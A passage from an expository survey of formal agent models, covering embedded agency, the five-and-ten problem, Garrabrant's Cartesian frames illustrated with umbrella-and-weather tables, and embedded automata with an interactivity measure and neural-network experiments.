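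The theorem holds even for agents that cannot see which state they are in, including those to which all the states look the same. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so after choosing a bet the agent can do no better than move at random until it has made all its attempts. It needs the probabilities only to choose the right bet. Since the goals refer to the real states of the environment, the agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the theorem fails, and an agent to which everything looks the same can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

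## An agent that carries an umbrella when it rains

All the models so far separate the agent from its environment and connect the two through fixed inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that real agents have no such boundary. A robot is made of the same material as the room it drives through. It is smaller than the world it has to model, and the world can change or break it. They call an agent that stands outside its environment "dualistic" and one that is part of it "embedded".

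"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He gets information only from the screen and acts only through the controller, he can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is playing real life. Her own decision is one more fact about the world she is trying to predict, her mind is too small to hold an accurate and detailed model of that world, and she can change herself for better or worse. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is a well-known theory of agents like Alexei. It allows for every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it.

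### What the automaton models already cover

Being smaller than the world causes little trouble for a situated automaton, because it can carry information about its environment without storing a model of it, as a thermometer does for a room. The designer does need a model but is also smaller than the world, so the designer's list of possible runs may omit what actually happens. *Embedded Agency* describes the same difficulty for a learning agent whose hypotheses cannot include the true universe.

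In the automaton models, an agent can also consist of ordinary parts. Rosenschein and Kaelbling ascribed knowledge to single wires and gates, and an analyst can do the same for any physical component with identifiable states. But the analyst has to choose the component beforehand and keep to that choice.

Damage is harder to represent. The environment can change an agent's local state, as when a fault leaves a thermometer stuck at LOW, but the program that turns local states into actions normally stays the same in every run. If a cosmic ray could rewrite the program, the analyst would have to treat the program as part of the local state and the hardware that executes it as fixed.

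The models work least well for an agent that reasons about its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant's example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If its program makes it take the $5, it does so in every run. "I take the $10" is then false at every point, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true at every point, and by the definition of K the agent knows it. The agent also knows that if it takes the $10, it gets $10, and it has no basis in K for preferring one statement to the other. Halpern and Moses turned to counterfactuals because their message sender had the same problem.

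An agent that has not yet decided can still reach the wrong choice by reasoning. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent spends a long time looking for proofs. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, which P implies, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
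2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. The agent can work through these two steps itself, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, anyone who can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves P and takes the $5.

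Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour often doesn't help. Suppose it almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Damaged circuits would have many other bad effects, so the agent expects turning right to go badly and keeps turning left. If it instead occasionally picks an action at random, it may learn what each action actually leads to, provided it faces similar situations often enough.

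### Two tables for an umbrella

Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later proposed a model that has no inputs or outputs at all. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple

C = (A, E, ·), with · : A × E → W

A is a set of ways the agent could be, and E is a set of ways the environment could be. The function takes an a from A and an e from E and gives the resulting possible world, a · e. A possible world here is usually a complete history, so it corresponds to a run in the earlier models rather than a point. Likewise, a member of A can be a policy for a whole year, not just a single movement. Mathematicians already knew these structures as Chu spaces.

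In Garrabrant's main example, the weather is either rain or sun, and the agent either carries an umbrella or does not. There are four possible worlds: ur, us, nr and ns. The first letter stands for umbrella or none, and the second for rain or sun. If the agent has to decide without knowing the weather, the frame is this table:

| Agent | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | ur | us |
| Leave it | nr | ns |

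If the agent sees the weather first, it has two more options:

| Agent | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | ur | us |
| Leave it | nr | ns |
| Carry it only in rain | ur | ns |
| Carry it only in sun | nr | us |

The agent's ability to see the weather appears only in the two extra rows, and neither table includes a window or a sensor. Garrabrant does not favour the natural reading, in which the first two rows are the basic options and the others are combinations of them. We could just as well say that the agent chooses whether to match the weather, and that "carry it" means matching in rain and not matching in sun.

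### Observing and controlling

A fact S is a set of possible worlds, as before. S is observable if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a such that for every column e

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e

For any two policies, the agent must also have the option of following the first if S is true and the second if it is not.

Let S be the fact that it is raining, {ur, nr}. In the first table, if a₀ is "carry it" and a₁ is "leave it", observability requires a row with ur under rain and ns under sun. The table has no such row, so rain is not observable. In the second table, the entry under rain can be ur or nr, the entry under sun can be us or ns, and all four combinations occur as rows. For any two rows, the table therefore also contains the row that matches the first under rain and the second under sun, so rain is observable.

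If we delete "carry it only in sun" from the second table, the agent can still carry the umbrella only in rain, but rain is no longer observable, because the definition also requires that the agent be able to leave the umbrella in rain and carry it in sun.

An agent controls a fact S if one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. In both tables the agent controls whether it carries the umbrella. In the second it also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather, {ur, ns}. The agent doesn't control whether it rains in either table.

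*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides for a talk, states the main theorem, which has a short proof: if E is not empty, no fact is both observable and controllable.

1. Suppose S is observable, and that some column e has an entry a₀ · e in S and another entry a₁ · e outside it.
2. Since S is observable, there is a row a for the policy "if S, follow a₁, and otherwise follow a₀".
3. If a · e is in S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is not in S. If a · e is not in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.
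4. If S is controllable, one row lies inside S and another outside, so every column has entries of both kinds. As long as there is at least one column, S cannot also be observable.

So the environment alone must determine whether an observable fact holds. This condition is not sufficient, because the weather also determines whether it rains in the first table, where rain is not observable.

### Observing compared with knowing

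Nothing similar holds for K. A robot that has just closed a door can still know that the door is closed, because it can be in a local state that occurs only when the door is closed. The table below compares the two notions for some variants of the umbrella agent. The third column concerns the agent's knowledge at the end of the day, and the fourth concerns a frame covering the whole day.

| Agent | Fact | Known? | Observable? |
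|---|---|---|---|
| Looks outside, then chooses | It is raining | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses, then looks outside | It is raining | Yes | No |
| Chooses, and remembers its choice | It has the umbrella | Yes | No |
| Has no choice to make and no window | It is raining | No | Yes |

(In the first two cases, "known" means that the agent knows whether the fact is true.)

An agent with only one row can observe everything, which looks odd because this includes facts about which it has no information. It can follow every conditional policy, since any policy of the form "if S, do this, and otherwise do that" tells it to do the same thing either way. Garrabrant accepts this consequence because observing something in a frame means being able to make one's choices depend on it.

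The middle two cases differ because of timing. K applies at a single point, which may come after the choice, whereas a frame treats all the agent's choices as still open. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) deals with this by moving the choices already made into the environment. In its example, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third.

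Yosef's frame at the start has eight rows, since he can pick either first digit and then has four ways to pick the third: always 0, always 1, the same as Zoe's digit or the opposite. It has four columns, because Zoe can pick 0, pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it. Zoe's digit is not observable in this frame, because in the column where she copies Yosef, the second digit is 1 in some rows and 0 in others.

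Once Yosef has picked the first digit, that choice becomes part of the environment. The four columns are now the four possible pairs of first and second digits, and the 16 rows are all the ways the third digit can depend on them. Zoe's digit and the first digit, which Yosef chose himself, are now both observable. Garrabrant proves that as more choices move into the environment, an agent can only lose control of facts and only gain observable ones.

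This brings observing closer to knowing. But the new frame lets the third digit depend in every possible way on Yosef's own first digit, so it assumes that he remembers his first digit, which a situated automaton might have forgotten.

Knowledge and observability also differ in what counts as possible. As with the halting robot, an agent's program limits the possibilities and so affects what the agent knows. Suppose the agent in the second table always follows "carry it only in rain". Then only ur and ns are possible, so a local state that records only the umbrella is enough for the agent to know whether it is raining. If the agent always carries the umbrella, the same local state gives no information about the weather. Observability does not depend on which row the agent will choose. If an analyst uses the program to delete the other rows, the agent has only one row left, so it controls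 nothing and trivially observes everything.

Adding a column can have as large an effect as adding a run in which the thermometer is stuck. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may strike before the agent is born. The second table then gets a third column with the same world, m, in every row. No row now lies entirely inside "the agent has the umbrella", so the agent no longer controls whether it has one. It can still ensure that it has the umbrella if there is no meteor.

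What an agent can observe also depends on how finely the analyst describes the worlds. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (Garrabrant, 2020), an AI system receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can do the calculation, which makes it hot, and then give the right or the wrong answer. It can also give a fixed answer, "prime" or "not prime", and either stay cool or get hot by wasting energy. If the worlds record only the number and the answer, the system can observe whether the number is prime. If they also record its temperature, it cannot, because it would have to be able to stay cool while answering "prime" for primes and "not prime" for other numbers, which is impossible without the calculation. K does not account for the effort of calculating, as in the example of the product of two primes.

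### Several agents in the same worlds

A frame is one way of dividing a set of worlds into an agent and an environment, and the same worlds allow others. If we swap the rows and columns of the first table, the weather becomes the agent and the person becomes part of the environment. The four umbrella worlds can be divided in at least these ways:

| Agent | Environment | Agent controls | Agent observes |
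|---|---|---|---|
| Person who cannot see the weather | Weather | The umbrella | Nothing |
| Weather | Person | The rain | Nothing |
| Person and weather together | One fixed possibility | Both | Nothing |
| Powerless bystander | Person and weather | Nothing | Both |

("Nothing" here leaves out facts that are true in all the worlds or in none.)

These divisions are more useful when agents overlap. In the example given in *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), we can treat a whole corporation as the agent, or its sales department, or a personal assistant in that department. The assistant is part of both larger agents, but when we treat the assistant as the agent, the rest of the sales department belongs to the environment. The theory has operations for combining agents into teams and for splitting them up. It can also treat a person who has made a commitment as part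 of the earlier person who was still free to choose.

Frames answer only part of the embedded-agency objection. They no longer treat the boundary as a basic feature of the world or require fixed input and output channels. But they assume that the agent can choose freely among the rows and do not specify which row it will choose, so they do not solve the five-and-ten problem. They also need a set of possible worlds to start from. Garrabrant regards extending them to logical uncertainty, such as not knowing whether a mathematical statement is true, as a major open problem, because one of the "possible" worlds would then be impossible.

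### An automaton inside its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a set of places inside the environment, whereas the rows of a frame don't specify where the agent is or what it consists of. The environment consists of infinitely many cells, each containing one of finitely many symbols. It has to be universal, meaning it can run any computer program, and local, meaning every cell changes by the same rule and depends on only finitely many other cells. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

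An embedded automaton consists of three regions of this environment: an input region X, an output region Y and a memory region Θ. If these contain x, y and θ, the automaton works as follows:

y = π(x, θ)

θ′ = u(x, θ)

These are much like the equations for LaValle's robots, except that the environment's own rule for changing cells, rather than separate machinery, carries out π and u. One step of the automaton may take k steps of the environment.

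Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if X is exactly the region that can influence the memory within those k steps, the automaton behaves like an ordinary agent with memory, acting on an environment it can only partly observe. The dualistic picture then correctly describes something that is physically part of its environment. In the Game of Life, a 10 by 10 memory has 44 cells around it that can affect it in one step and 96 that can affect it in two, and the input has to include all of them. This also accounts for damage, since anything that could disturb the memory counts as an input, and a damaged memory is another internal state.

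Any finite patch of cells, even an empty one, has a boundary of this kind, so the definition does not pick out the patches we would ordinarily call agents. An analyst still has to choose the regions, as with frames. The definition doesn't explain choice either, because the environment's rule already determines what the automaton will do.

The number of internal states limits an automaton's capacity. A memory of ten black-or-white cells has 1,024 states, so if its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. It can produce a pattern with a longer period only if its input changes. Memory therefore limits which tasks are possible, whereas the previous section started with a task and found the smallest memory a robot needed for it. An embedded automaton also cannot be arbitrarily small or fast, so in general it cannot observe its environment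 in full detail or at every step.

### Rewarding an agent for continuing to learn

Lewandowski and colleagues use this setting to study agents that must keep learning because the world is too big for them to learn completely. They propose a measure called interactivity. Let L(s) be the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and let L(s | t) be the length of the shortest program that does so when given t. An agent's behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, and over a fixed number of future steps

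interactivity = L(future behaviour) − L(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is simple. So does one that acts on coin tosses, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires a complex future that the past makes predictable.

Their first theorem about this measure puts the highest interactivity an agent can reach between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, apart from constants. The upper limit is convincing for an agent that generates all its behaviour itself. But inputs count as behaviour too, and they can be far more complex than the agent. Suppose an automaton with a handful of states faces a screen that repeats the same million random digits forever. Its future inputs are complex, but its past inputs make them completely predictable, so its interactivity is high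 although its capacity is tiny. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition on the inputs.

No algorithm can calculate L in general, so in practice it is replaced with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future behaviour. One copy of the predictor stays frozen and another keeps learning, and interactivity is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error. According to a second theorem, an agent is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. For the predictor, this follows from the definition, because if it stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If the agent's policy for choosing actions stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn it, and further learning then no longer reduces the predictor's error.

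In the experiments, the agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor forecast the actions, and a neural network chose them to maximise interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of network. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained their interactivity. They produced wave-like actions that a fixed linear predictor could predict only briefly. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Wider linear networks did slightly better than narrow ones, and deeper ones did much better, though their scores fluctuated more.

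The networks had at most four layers, and the training method looked ten steps ahead, which made each calculation as deep as a 40-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge this depth can make training unstable and may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of network. The experiments had no external environment, so they tested the learning objective but not the definition of an embedded automaton.
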